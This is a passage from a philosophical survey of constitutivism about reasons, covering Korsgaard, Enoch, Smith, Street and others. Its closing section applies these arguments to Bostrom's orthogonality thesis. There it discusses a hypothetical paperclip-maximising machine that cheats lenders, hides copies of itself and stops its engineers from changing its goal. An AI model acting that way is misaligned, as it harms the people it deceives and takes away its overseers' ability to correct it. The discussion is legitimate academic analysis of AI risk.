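
Paakkunainen supports this with an observation about explanation. The arrangement of a ball's particles makes it round, but the arrangement doesn't have to be round itself, and no second round thing is needed to explain the first. She likewise doubts that facts about agency need a further reason behind them before they can explain our reasons. Constitutivists could not use a further reason from outside agency without giving up their theory, and if it came from agency, they would have to explain it in the same way as all the others. So it would not help them in either case, and she finds it hard to see how its absence could hurt them.

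This seems to be the best reply to the demand as Enoch first put it. Someone who explains why a fact is a reason for me to keep my promise has done what she set out to do. She doesn't also have to give me a reason to be the kind of being that has reasons.

The comparison with chess still matters, though, as Paakkunainen recognises. The rules of chess make a move good *as a chess move*, but this alone gives nobody a reason to make it. Someone could play a game of stealing food from children very well, and even be unable to stop, without having any reason to take the food. Constitutivists must therefore explain why being good *as an exercise of agency* is different. If Korsgaard persuaded a tyrant that his massacres were defective actions, he could still ask why that counts against them. Paakkunainen thinks that constitutivists already needed to explain this before Enoch wrote, and that Enoch's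 objection gives them nothing further to explain. Perhaps so, but Enoch's examples make it much easier to see that they have not yet explained it.

### Martians and Saturnians

Leffler accepts Ferrero's point that agents can't consistently ask the question from outside agency. He tries to revive the objection with beings who were never agents in the constitutivist's sense but are too intelligent to dismiss as parrots or squirrels. The behaviour of one group, the Martians, comes from pairs of beliefs and desires, as in the Humean theory of action. The behaviour of another group, the Saturnians, comes from "besires", single states that both represent the world and motivate them to act. Neither group acts on maxims or tests them for universality, and the categorical imperative plays no part in explaining what they do.

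By Korsgaard's standards, these beings are not agents. But a Martian can judge that some facts favour one course and some another, weigh them and reach a conclusion. He can tell you why he did something. Leffler thinks such beings plainly have reasons, or something that plays the same role. They can also ask whether to become agents like us, and the answer would matter to them, because new norms would apply to them if they did. If Leffler is right, Korsgaard has explained at best why *some* beings have reasons, and we should prefer a theory that explains why all beings with reasons have them.

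Constitutivists might say that Martians have reasons of a different kind. Korsgaard already recognises more than one kind of agency, since she holds that animals act on principles of a sort, which their instincts supply. Leffler replies that a different kind of reason is plausible for animals but not for beings who deliberate as we do. We can always add to the description of the Martians until nothing distinguishes their reasons from ordinary human ones.

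But the more Leffler adds to his description of Martians, the less clear it is that they fall outside Korsgaard's account. A Martian who judges that rain counts in favour of staying indoors today seems committed to its counting in favour tomorrow, unless something has changed. If so, the Martian satisfies the categorical imperative in her narrow sense, even if he has never thought about maxims. Leffler mentions a reviewer's similar suggestion and doesn't rule it out, but he thinks it would take a lot of argument to show that pairs of beliefs and desires require any such commitment.

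A Martian who treats like cases alike is an agent by the thinner of Korsgaard's tests, but he might still give no weight to the pain of strangers. He would then resist only the moral part of her theory, while deliberating as well as anyone.

### Thin and thick agency

The Martians illustrate a dilemma that critics associate with Evan Tiffany and Kieran Setiya. Everyone who asks "Why be an agent?" is already an agent in a thin sense, but little follows from that, while a good deal follows from a thicker kind of agency that people can do without. Setiya has argued that what is constitutive of action is too slight to support substantive norms. In a 2012 article, Tiffany accepted that the question is self-defeating when asked from outside all agency. But he argued that the agency nobody can step outside is minimal, perhaps just the ability to act for reasons. Constitutivists derive their norms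 from a much richer kind, which a person can decline and still deliberate.

In defending constitutivism, Ferrero distinguishes the general concept of agency from particular conceptions of it, such as Korsgaard's account in terms of self-constitution. His argument about jurisdiction and closure concerns only the general concept, and he concedes that this may be too thin a basis for deriving norms. He also considers a shmagent who rejects self-constitution but goes on choosing and giving reasons, and he classifies this person as an agent with a different view of what agency involves. This saves constitutivism as a general strategy, but it allows that someone can reject self-constitution and remain an agent, which Korsgaard must deny.

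Korsgaard's own notion occupies several positions on the scale from thin to thick:

| What being an agent requires | Whether someone who deliberates can decline it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to what one takes to be reasons | No | No ends |
| Acting on principles that treat like cases alike | No, if Korsgaard's argument against particularistic willing works | Pursuing an end for one occasion only |
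| Having a principle that holds one together well | Apparently yes, if "well" means justly, since the efficient tyrant deliberates | Depends on what "well" means |
| Treating reasons as public | Apparently yes, since the rivals with guns deliberate | Ends that leave no room for other people's claims |

Her premises belong near the top of this table and her moral conclusions at the bottom. She argues that each requirement leads to the next, so she does not simply switch from one notion to another. If all her arguments worked, anyone with the thin kind of agency would be committed to the thick kind. The dilemma, unlike Enoch's objection, therefore has no force against a derivation that succeeds. It matters because her critics have most reason to doubt the steps from the second row to the third and fourth.

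Leffler defends constitutivists against Tiffany on similar grounds. Constitutivists already hold that agency involves much more than a minimal ability, so it begs the question to assume that there is also a weaker kind that matters for norms. He asks why we should believe in more than one kind. Elijah Millgram suggests a reason, which is that "action" may be like "game", a word that covers many activities with no single feature in common. Even if we can't help playing some game, it doesn't follow that we must play one with a ball. Likewise, even if we can't help acting, our actions might have no interesting aim in common. Millgram's suggestion is hard to establish, but constitutivists can't assume that it is false, since they need agency to be one thing to derive anything from it.

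Korsgaard faces a further difficulty because she counts the tyrant as a defective agent. Since he is already an agent, he can ask why he should be a *better* one. A man in a desert may know that a sound roof is a constitutive standard of houses and still leave a hole in his because he likes to see the stars. Even if nobody can avoid being an agent, it doesn't follow that anyone has to be a good one. Silverstein would answer that the tyrant's question is an ordinary practical question, which agency's own norm settles. But if the tyrant doubts that this norm determines what he has reason to do, this answer only restates the claim he doubts.

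### Agency as an ideal

Some philosophers no longer try to show that we can't escape the thick kind of agency, and argue instead that we have good reason to want it. In Leffler's restatement of the objection, they deny the first premise rather than the second. Michael Smith has the most developed theory of this type. He explains a person's reasons by what she would desire if she were a perfectly functioning agent, with fully coherent beliefs and desires. Since the theory appeals to an ideal, it doesn't matter that nobody lives up to it, and the theory might even explain the reasons of non-human agents such as Martians.

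Leffler thinks this raises the old question in a new form: why listen to an ideal adviser rather than a "shmideal" one, who is slightly less than perfect? An imperfect knife can cut bread well enough, and an imperfect adviser might likewise give good enough advice. He imagines a version of himself who prefers lasagne to macaroni cheese, macaroni cheese to carbonara, and carbonara to lasagne. These preferences are incoherent, but if this adviser always prefers spaghetti bolognese to all three, he can still clearly recommend it for dinner.

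Smith holds that the desires of ideal agents have authority because people find out what they have reason to do by deliberating well. Leffler answers that we may only need to deliberate well enough, and that hidden conflicts among desires we never consult need not affect the result. To prefer an ideal agent's advice, we would first have to know how the value of good agency bears on our choices, for example whether we should have as much of it as possible or only enough. A philosopher could try to settle this before explaining our reasons in terms of ideal agency, but if she appealed to a value that does not come from agency itself, she would be conceding Enoch's point that constitutivists need an independent norm.

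## Other accounts of what unifies an agent

Philosophers who reject Korsgaard's argument can still agree that a person needs something to unify their conflicting desires. Plans or a wish to make sense to oneself might do this, and neither has to be a law for all rational beings.

### Plans and policies

In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman argues that people settle some questions in advance because they have too little time to think everything through when they act, and because they need to coordinate what they do now with other people and with what they will do later.

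Suppose a woman decides in January to run a marathon in April. Her decision gives her problems to solve, such as when to train and how to get to the start. It also rules out a skiing trip on the same weekend, so she has fewer options to compare. She can leave the details until she needs them, and she doesn't normally reconsider her decision each morning. Bratman thinks people who plan this way must keep their plans consistent with each other and with their beliefs, work out the means in time, and not reconsider without good reason.

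A person also has to settle which of her desires should count when she makes plans. In the essays collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007), Bratman says that people do this by adopting *self-governing policies*. A man might have a policy of giving no weight to his wish for revenge, even though he still feels it. This policy has the role that Korsgaard gives to a principle of choice. Bratman thinks it represents the man's own standpoint, and isn't just one more force in him, partly because such policies create and maintain the psychological continuities over time that Parfit described, such as the link between an intention and the later act. Bratman adds that the policy must not conflict with the man's other self-governing policies.

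The man's policy covers many occasions, but he needn't think that anyone else should ignore a wish for revenge. Without assuming anything about morality, Bratman's account also explains what is wrong with Jeremy, the student who drops each plan as soon as he has a new desire. But an efficient tyrant plans as well as anyone. The account excludes only combinations of ends that a person can't pursue together, and the person can choose which to give up.

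The main difficulty is that people can become estranged from their own policies. A woman may have given her father's opinion great weight in every decision for years. This policy organises her life and no other policy opposes it, yet she may one day feel that she was following his judgment rather than her own all along. Bratman could say that she is now forming a rival policy, and that the old one did represent her own standpoint until then. Korsgaard would find this hard to accept, because a policy can organise someone's life for a long time without her endorsing it.

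Bratman's account describes what unifies agents who plan, and he doesn't claim that every agent does. A cat stalking a bird acts for an end without any policy about its desires. A being without plans could therefore escape the account's requirements and still act. *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* (Walden 2018) discusses an argument of Elijah Millgram's that would count this limited scope in the account's favor. Millgram compares theories of action with styles of computer programming. Programmers had to invent structured programming, and it would be crazy for them to argue about which style is metaphysically necessary. He suggests that the structure of action is also an engineering problem, so philosophers should ask which structures we can build and what they are good for. On this view, plans are a good solution for creatures with long lives and little time to think.

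### Making sense to oneself

Velleman thinks all action has a single aim, self-understanding. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he imagines a man walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't think what he is doing there. The man stops and doesn't go on until he remembers. Velleman takes this to show that people want to know what they are doing while they do it.

One can get this knowledge by watching oneself and looking for an explanation, but it is much easier to decide what one will do and then do it. So a woman who expects to go for a run has an extra motive for running, because her own behavior would puzzle her if she did something else. This motive reinforces whichever of her desires makes most sense given what she believes about herself, and so helps settle conflicts between them. On Velleman's account, it also makes the outcome hers.

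Such an agent has some reason to prefer ends that fit together, since a life of unrelated projects is hard to understand. In *How We Get Along* (2009), Velleman compares a person to an actor who improvises the part of himself, usually with other actors. They can play a scene more easily, such as ordering a meal or saying goodbye to a friend, if they share an understanding of how it goes. Velleman thinks this gradually pushes people towards more moral ways of life. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) classes his view among those that stop short of deriving morality but claim something close to it.

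But an action can make perfect sense and still be bad. A man who has always run away from trouble will be least surprised at himself if he runs away again. Velleman could reply that a coward who despises cowardice doesn't make good sense to himself when he runs, but this helps only if the coward is ashamed. A tyrant may make very good sense to himself and to his subjects, since everyone knows how rulers and frightened subjects behave. Even Jeremy can explain his evening by saying he is easily distracted.

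### Self-knowledge and resistance

Paul Katsafanas, who takes his account of human motives from the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, defends two aims in his 2013 book *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*. One is to act in ways we approve of and would still approve of if we knew more about what caused our actions. He thinks people who deliberate have this aim. Suppose a man sues his brother over an inheritance and believes he is standing up for fairness. If he would be ashamed of the lawsuit once he learned that envy was driving him, he is not fully active in bringing it. Like Korsgaard, Katsafanas wants to separate what a person does from what merely happens in him, but his test doesn't require the man to act on a universal principle.

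The second aim comes from Nietzsche's idea of a will to power. An ordinary desire usually goes away when a person gets what she wants. A drive, such as curiosity or aggression, moves a person to engage in a kind of activity, and its objects are mostly occasions for that activity. A curious person who solves one puzzle looks for another. Katsafanas argues that people acting on a drive therefore also want resistance to overcome, as climbers do when they climb to a summit they could reach by cable car. He also argues that drives move people whenever they act after reflection.

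The first of these aims counts against ends that a person could keep only by staying ignorant of her motives, and the second counts against a life of pure comfort. Katsafanas uses them to criticise and revise the values people already have, so other values still supply most of the content. But neither aim favours morality. Gibbard's coherent Caligula could know exactly why he enjoys cruelty and still approve of it, and the second aim favours seizing a throne over contented gardening, because seizing a throne meets more resistance.

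It is also doubtful that everyone who acts on reflection wants obstacles. People take painkillers, look for a parking space near the door and hope the queue will be short. Katsafanas could say that they are saving their energy for harder things, but many of them only want to rest. Leffler (2019), in *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, argues that the leading constitutivist theories, including Velleman's and Katsafanas's, rest on implausible assumptions about agency.

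Critics charge Korsgaard with sliding from a thin kind of agency to a thicker, optional one, and Velleman and Katsafanas face the same charge. Walden points out that this charge applies to only one argument at a time, so it can't rule out a better argument. A constitutivist might also start openly with our own kind of agency. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics describes this approach, on which human drives could have been different but are too entrenched for us to escape. Katsafanas's norms might then bind human beings but not every possible agent.

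Even for human beings, the two theories can imply conflicting advice. A timid man may understand himself best if he stays at home, but he would better satisfy the will to power by climbing a mountain. In *Constitutivism about Reasons*, Karl Schafer raises the general problem that different descriptions of what we are often imply different proper functions for us, so a constitutivist must determine which one grounds our reasons.

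### Smith's argument from coherence

Michael Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, starts from the Humean view that a desire and a belief together move a person to act. On this view, we can criticise her beliefs and her choice of means, but it seems we can't criticise her *final desires*, her desires for things for their own sake. A man whose only final desire was to have fun might then torture a baby for fun without being irrational. Smith tries to avoid this conclusion by asking what makes someone a *good* agent.

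Like Korsgaard with her houses, Smith relies on kinds that set a standard for their members, an idea he takes from the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Burglar is such a kind, since some burglars are better at it than others, but pebble is not. *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism, understood in this way, is Aristotelianism in new terms. According to Smith, agents are beings that can know the world they live in and realise their final desires in it. An ideal agent would exercise both capacities fully in a wide range of possible circumstances.

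The capacities to realise one's desires and to know the world can conflict. Suppose a woman has a final desire to believe that her son is innocent. If she were ideal at realising her desires, she would believe it whether or not it was true, but if she were ideal at knowing the world, she would believe it only if the evidence supported it. A Humean can't reply that an ideal agent has no such desires, because on Hume's view even an ideal agent may have a final desire for anything.

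The Humean could instead accept the conflict and score her separately on the two capacities. Smith thinks we should settle for this only if nothing would make her more coherent. But he thinks the conflict would disappear if she also had a final desire not to interfere with her own capacity for knowledge, and if that desire always overrode her wish about her son. He can think of no other state of mind that would resolve the conflict equally well, so he concludes that every ideal agent has this desire.

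Smith then extends the argument over time. He thinks someone who wants to believe something later, whatever the evidence, falls as far short of the ideal as someone who wants to believe it now, because being ideal now includes being ready to remain so. An agent can't directly control what she will think next year, but she can avoid sabotaging her later self and try to preserve its capacities. An ideal agent therefore also wants to do both, and to protect her later power to realise her desires, so she won't obstruct any new desires she may acquire. Parfit's Russian nobleman does badly by this standard because he obstructs an older self who will want something else.

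In the last step, Smith extends the argument to other people. An agent directly controls only her present beliefs and desires. She does not directly control those she will have next year, or her neighbour's, and Smith sees no deep difference between the two. He thinks it would be arbitrary for her to care about her own later capacities and not about those of other people whom her actions affect. He concludes that all ideal agents have the same two overriding final desires, which he calls the desires to *help and not interfere*. They want not to interfere with anyone's exercise of these capacities, and to do what they can to ensure that people who depend on them have such capacities to exercise.

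Since Smith explains a person's reasons by what her ideal self would want, he concludes that everyone has reason to help others and not interfere with them. He uses this to explain more familiar duties. If a young man promises to meet a friend at the cinema but doesn't go because he doesn't feel like it, he has given her a false belief and led her to spend her evening on a desire she had no chance of satisfying. A father who tells his daughter that books are full of useless information and that she can trust nobody outside the family damages her capacities when she is relying on him to develop them.

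If the argument works, it establishes the strongest kind of limit. A woman whose only final end is collecting stamps can't be an ideal agent, because an ideal agent would have at least two more final ends and would rank them above collecting stamps.

### Bukoski's objections

In *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, Bukoski (2016) challenges both Smith's derivation of these desires and their connection with reasons. Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, answers several of Bukoski's objections, though she isn't convinced that Smith's project will succeed.

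As Lindeman explains, Bukoski thinks Smith uses "ideal agent" in two senses. In the argument from coherence, it means an agent who is excellent by the standards of agency. In Smith's theory of reasons, it means someone who is fully rational and so well placed to judge what is desirable. The first agent may have desires that the second lacks. Lindeman replies that someone can't be well placed to judge if she gets the right answer only by luck, so a fully rational adviser needs all the relevant facts and desires that stop her from deceiving herself. This reply works well for the desire to protect one's own capacity for knowledge. It is less clear why indifference to strangers would make someone a poor judge of what is desirable, so the reply needs Smith's further argument about other people.

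Bukoski also asks why an ideal agent should try to remain ideal, since a good missile destroys itself when it reaches its target. He suspects that Smith has chosen, without enough justification, the picture of agency that best suits the derivation of morality. Lindeman answers that anything with a function must last until it has done its work. A missile's heat-seeking system, for example, has to keep going until it has guided the missile to the target. An agent's work, however, is never complete. She uses Kieran Setiya's distinction between activities that aim at an end point, such as telling a joke, and activities that don't, such as spending time with friends or caring for one's family.

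Some final desires do have an end point. If the stamp collector wants only to own every stamp that one country has issued, she will one day have nothing left to do, and until then she may look somewhat like the missile. Lindeman could reply that the function of agency is to realise whatever final desires a person has, and that the collector might acquire new ones. This is reasonable if agency has that function, but Lindeman says she has not argued that it does.

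The step to other people is the most doubtful. My future self is me, or at least continuous with me, and a stranger is not. According to Lindeman, Bukoski objects that Smith hasn't explained why this difference is irrelevant, and that assuming morality is impartial would beg the question. Lindeman thinks Smith has a better argument, which relies on agents' dependence on each other. For example, a woman who wants to know about the world needs other people not to deceive her, and she may need them to teach her. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, finds a similar argument in Smith's earlier work.

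Lindeman argues that an ideal agent has whatever she *might* need to remain ideal, however unlikely she is to need it. Since the agent can't foresee whom she will depend on, and it could be anyone, she is best equipped if she cares about everyone's capacities, not just those of the people she is likely to need.

But anyone who might help an ideal agent might also harm her, which is why tyrants keep some of their subjects ignorant and weak. Lindeman says in a footnote that by helping someone I may help him hinder me later, and that Smith must explain why this doesn't count as undermining myself. If remote chances of help are enough to give an ideal agent a desire to help people, then remote chances of harm seem enough to give her a desire to disable them. To favor the first desire over the second, Smith has to show that the agent has more to gain from capable people than to fear from them.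 This is often true, but it depends on her circumstances.

Lindeman doesn't answer Bukoski's remaining objection, that Smith's two desires don't lead to anything much like ordinary morality. Davis notes that Smith's requirements concern people's rational capacities and not their well-being, so pain would matter only through its effect on those capacities.

The two desires can also conflict. Davis gives the example of someone who chooses to take drugs that may damage his mind. If I stop him, I interfere with his exercise of his capacities now, and if I don't, I fail to help him keep them. This is awkward for Smith, who introduced the desires to make an ideal agent more coherent. Davis argues that the priority is not interfering, which on the stronger version of his view is always required, while helping is required only sometimes.

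### Coherent eccentrics

The International Encyclopedia of Ethics classes the American philosopher Sharon Street with Smith as a Humean, because both start from a modest picture of agency, but Street draws the opposite conclusion from it. Her *Humean constructivism* holds that a person's reasons are whatever follows from her own values, given the facts. The nature of valuing determines only how her attitudes must fit together. Suppose a woman claims that she has decisive reason to be in Rome tonight and knows that only a plane will get her there, but sees no reason at all to take one. She doesn't really believe that she has a reason to be in Rome. Relations like this between attitudes hold for anyone who values anything. What a person values depends on her history, and agency as such does not favour valuing one thing over another.

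Street defends this view with characters she calls *ideally coherent eccentrics*. One comes from Parfit, who imagined a man with the usual concern for his future, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. On Monday he accepts agony tomorrow to avoid a slight headache today. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought him plainly irrational. In a 2009 paper, Street argues that if we imagine him in enough detail to be sure that his attitudes fit together, he is very strange but not irrational.

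Smith would say that the man fails as an agent on Monday because he prevents his later self from getting what he will want then. Street can reply that this criticism relies on the man's Tuesday values, and that his Monday values don't conflict. They disagree about whether being a good agent now includes looking after the agent one will become. Bukoski used the example of the missile to challenge the assumption that it does.

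In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concedes a point that helps Street. In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, he asked which final desires would survive reasoned criticism, an approach he now thinks fails. He grants that people's desires can be general and appear fully coherent, yet differ greatly from one person to another. In 1994 he dealt with this by adding that desires are beyond criticism only if everyone would converge on them.

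Smith now starts with a version of Descartes's argument. Someone who wonders what she can know by reflection alone discovers that she exists. Smith argues that she could not discover this unless she were an agent in a world of causes and effects, and concludes that agency is part of the basic structure of the world. Street could accept this and still deny that the standards of agency include concern for one's later self or for other people.

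The main objection to Street's own view is that it gives Caligula no reason to stop torturing people if nothing he values counts against torture. She accepts this consequence. The rest of us may have excellent reasons to restrain him, but many philosophers find it incredible that his victims' agony gives him no reason to stop.

Leffler looks for a position between Street's and Smith's. He starts with a Humean account of agency and argues that everyone has reason to cooperate with other cooperative agents so that each can satisfy their other desires. This would rule out more aims than Street's view does, but it seems to offer less protection to people who can't cooperate, such as the baby in Smith's example.

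| Account | What unifies the agent | Limit on ends | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bratman | Plans, and policies about which desires to count | Form only | A policy can organise someone's life without speaking for her |
| Velleman | The aim of understanding oneself | Form only, with some pressure towards shared and more moral ways of life | A coward or tyrant can make perfect sense to himself |
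| Katsafanas | Approval that survives self-knowledge, and the aim of overcoming resistance | Excludes some ends, such as pure comfort, but not cruelty | Many deliberate actions don't aim at resistance |
| Smith | Overriding desires to help and not interfere | Requires particular ends | Concern for one's own capacities need not extend to everyone's |
| Street | Values that fit together from the agent's own point of view | Form only | Caligula may have no reason to stop |

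## What the argument would show about intelligent machines with arbitrary goals

Korsgaard and Smith mean their conclusions to hold for every agent, which would include a machine built to pursue some trivial goal. Many people who worry about advanced AI assume that such a machine could become extremely intelligent without its goal getting any better. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this assumption the *orthogonality thesis*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, his term for a final end.

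Bostrom's examples of possible goals are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He claims only that these combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not that they are easy to build.

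Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Some philosophers think rationality requires more than this skill. Bostrom takes no position on whether Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays is irrational, since such a man could still plan superbly. He also allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, but a machine might lack some faculty that full rationality requires and still be very good at achieving its goals. He therefore leaves open whether reason in this fuller sense limits what one can aim at. He focuses on the narrower skill because it matters most for predicting what a system will do.

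### Armstrong's defence

Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong defended a slightly narrower thesis in *General purpose intelligence* (2013). He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for any agent to handle.

Armstrong mentions an argument much like Korsgaard's, from Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978). Gewirth, an American philosopher, argued that consistency requires every agent to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being, and A. Kornai later proposed this as a starting point for thinking about the morality of AI. Armstrong sets the debate about moral realism aside as too contentious and doesn't look for a mistake in Gewirth's reasoning, because his question is mainly the empirical one of which motivations people could actually build into an AI. He also thinks the word "intelligence" is misleading and "efficiency" would be better,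 because it sounds plausible that all human-designed rational beings would share a morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" would accomplish the same task.

Armstrong's main argument is that anyone who denies the thesis must accept a very strong claim, that there is some goal no efficient machine could have, even if a society spent a million years and huge resources trying to build one. He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. People could connect it to an ordinary AI with any goal they liked. The AI would ask the oracle about the results of its options and choose the best one for its goal, and the two together would be superintelligent. Anyone who denies this would have to say that nobody could ever build an oracle.

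Armstrong separates two ways in which the thesis could be false. All superintelligences that people design might end up with one of a few goals, which he calls *convergence*, or, more weakly, there might be large categories of goals that none of them could have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes him for arguing only against convergence. This is a little unfair, since he says his argument also counts against the weaker claim, though less strongly. But Korsgaard's defenders would make the weaker claim, since her moral law would exclude some ends and permit countless others.

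A reader of an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence* suggested that a machine might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that this ability might also lead every such machine to the same goal. Armstrong replied that he wanted to show this was very unlikely, not impossible. The reader still thought it more likely than Armstrong did. Korsgaard could offer an argument rather than only a suggestion, but her argument doesn't cover what a machine needs in order to improve.

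### The missing premises

Korsgaard's argument and Bostrom's thesis can both be true. Her argument concerns what an agent is committed to, and his thesis concerns which goals a skilled planner could have. To refute the orthogonality thesis, a defender of Korsgaard would need three claims:

1. Anything with enough skill in means-end reasoning is an agent in Korsgaard's sense.
2. Every such agent is committed to the moral law.
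3. Anything with that much skill will live up to this commitment, at least well enough to give up immoral ends.

Korsgaard argues only for the claim about commitment. Her theory gives reason to doubt that skill always brings agency. On her account, someone who wills an end guides herself by the requirement to take the means. A chess program reliably finds the means to checkmate, but this doesn't show that it guides itself by any requirement. So a system could have all the skill Bostrom has in mind without being an agent in her sense.

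She also can't assume that skilled agents live up to their commitments, because she counts the tyrant as an agent who does not.

### A machine that makes paperclips

Suppose engineers build a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It predicts markets and people better than any human can. It borrows money to buy wire, promises to repay, and defaults as soon as defaulting will produce more paperclips. It hides copies of itself and stops the engineers from changing its goal. Bostrom argues that almost any final goal would give a planner reasons to act in these ways, since the planner will usually achieve more if it survives and keeps the same goal.

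A defender of Korsgaard might deny that this machine is an agent. Its engineers gave it its goal, and if it can't consider whether to pursue that goal, the goal drives it much as a craving drives an addict. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) similarly argues that norms can't govern a system that does nothing but maximise an objective. To be governed by norms, a system must be able to keep certain boundaries and stop when something threatens them, which requires a control structure outside the maximising process. For example, a witness who truthfully says "The defendant was at the scene" has an obligation that she could keep or break, while a recording that produces the same sentence has no such obligation.

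If this is right, we should expect the machine to cross any line when doing so produces more paperclips, and not to respond to moral arguments. If the answer doesn't imply this, it gives us no prediction about the machine. The bank loses its money whether or not we call the default an action, just as Enoch's shmagent carries on regardless of what philosophers call him. If anything, this answer should make a worried person more worried, because requirements that come from agency would not apply to the machine.

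Suppose instead that the machine can consider its goal and has decided to keep it. The defender can then call it a defective agent, and how it would behave depends on the defect. If it were like Jeremy, it would abandon each scheme for the next and make very few paperclips. If it were like Plato's oligarch, it would lose control of itself once it had nothing to fear. But by hypothesis the machine plans well, and because it has only one goal, it has no other desires to suppress. Its remaining defect is that other people could not share its principle, and this need not make it any worse at producing paperclips.

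This answer is somewhat reassuring, because an agent with a commitment to the moral law might come to recognise that commitment. But the machine would have to recognise it before doing much harm, and it has a reason to avoid any line of thought that might lead it to give up its goal.

Only the claim that the machine could not be so skilled would reassure someone worried about its effects. On this view, a machine with such a goal would either stop improving at some point or lose the goal as it improved. Experience could show this to be false, and Korsgaard's argument doesn't directly support it. A defender would have to explain which of the machine's calculations about wire or loans would go wrong because it ignored the claims of the people it cheats. Swindlers often understand their victims well enough to cheat them, even if nobody can understand people fully without caring about them. The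 machine could also get its predictions from a system that doesn't share its goal, such as Armstrong's oracle. And the limit on its skill would have to be low enough to stop the machine before it did great harm, such as using up the world's steel.

### Whether a machine must make its goals cohere

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to establish a connection between intelligence and ethics that would support this third answer. He says that if Kant and Korsgaard are right, and if a being must be a coherent agent to be intelligent, then every superintelligence will be ethical. But he considers this highly controversial, mentions Gibbard's coherent Caligula, and looks for another way to make the connection.

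Petersen begins with how hard it is to specify a goal. An instruction to make as many paperclips as possible doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could use because the machine had turned all the paper and people into paperclips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine will have to learn what its goal is. But learning seems to require a standard of correctness, and then meeting that standard looks like the machine's real final goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, since it is definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal. The machine would adjust its beliefs and its understanding of its goal until they fitted together, much as people do when they work out what they want from life.

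Petersen thinks coherence also has to extend over time. Street describes a woman, Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. Like Korsgaard's Russian nobleman, she is working against her later self. A coherent machine would avoid this by making sure its later selves shared its goal.

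For software, however, it is unclear what counts as a later self, because a program can copy itself and there may be no sharp difference between its own future and a descendant's. Bostrom suggested that such beings might be better distinguished by the goals that connect them, which he called "teleological threads". Petersen adds that these threads also connect a machine to its designers. As their successor, it will try to make its goal cohere with theirs, and they presumably wanted paperclips that people could use. Even if the designer was a mad scientist bent on revenge, she too was a successor of other people, and the machine will see no sharp line between her goals and everyone else's. It will therefore look for a goal that fits with all of them, and Petersen thinks that this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

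The hardest step to accept is the one from caring about successors to caring about predecessors. The machine has a reason to care what its successors want, because they will be making its paperclips. It has a similar reason to care what its predecessors wanted only if it already treats their wishes as evidence of what its goal is. Otherwise it could understand those wishes without adopting them, as a woman may understand exactly why her parents wanted her to be a doctor and still become a painter. Engineers might be able to build a machine that treats its predecessors' wishes as evidence, but then its good behaviour would depend on their design and not just on coherence.

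Petersen admits that his argument doesn't cover goals simple enough to program in advance. If engineers could define a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, within exact tolerances, the machine might have nothing to learn. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

Korsgaard's argument is meant to apply to anyone who acts, whereas Petersen's depends on how machines acquire goals and how easily software can be copied. But Petersen's argument, unlike Korsgaard's, predicts how a machine would behave.

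### Whether an intelligent machine would reconsider its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticise a common argument that AI could end human existence. The argument assumes that machines may become superintelligent and escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). Müller and Cannon think these two assumptions use "intelligence" in different senses. To escape our control, a machine would need general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only if "intelligence" means skill in reaching a given goal.

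Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. People who fear it suppose that it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances, but that it could not realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this arbitrary. They ask why a program that can consider things beyond the board, such as its power supply, could not also consider whether anything matters more than winning.

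Korsgaard also starts from the ability to step back, but she argues that it commits a person to particular principles. Müller and Cannon claim only that a generally intelligent being could reflect on its goals and perhaps revise them. They distinguish this from the thesis that more intelligent beings would automatically be more ethical, which they describe as presumably Kantian. They even think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept them, though they don't advocate this view. They also concede that a machine with merely instrumental intelligence could do very great damage, and the paperclip machine might be such a machine.

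In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung replied that a machine may be able to reconsider its goal yet have no motive to change it. If its only goal is to make paperclips, changing that goal will probably mean fewer paperclips. It could write excellent papers on ethics without caring about their conclusions.

Korsgaard would object that Dung assumes a machine can get reasons only from goals it already has. On her view, a being that asks whether to act on an incentive needs a reason to do so, and "it would produce more paperclips" only restates the incentive. This objection is fair if the machine asks that question, but Dung's argument requires only that a machine might never ask it, or might accept a bad answer.

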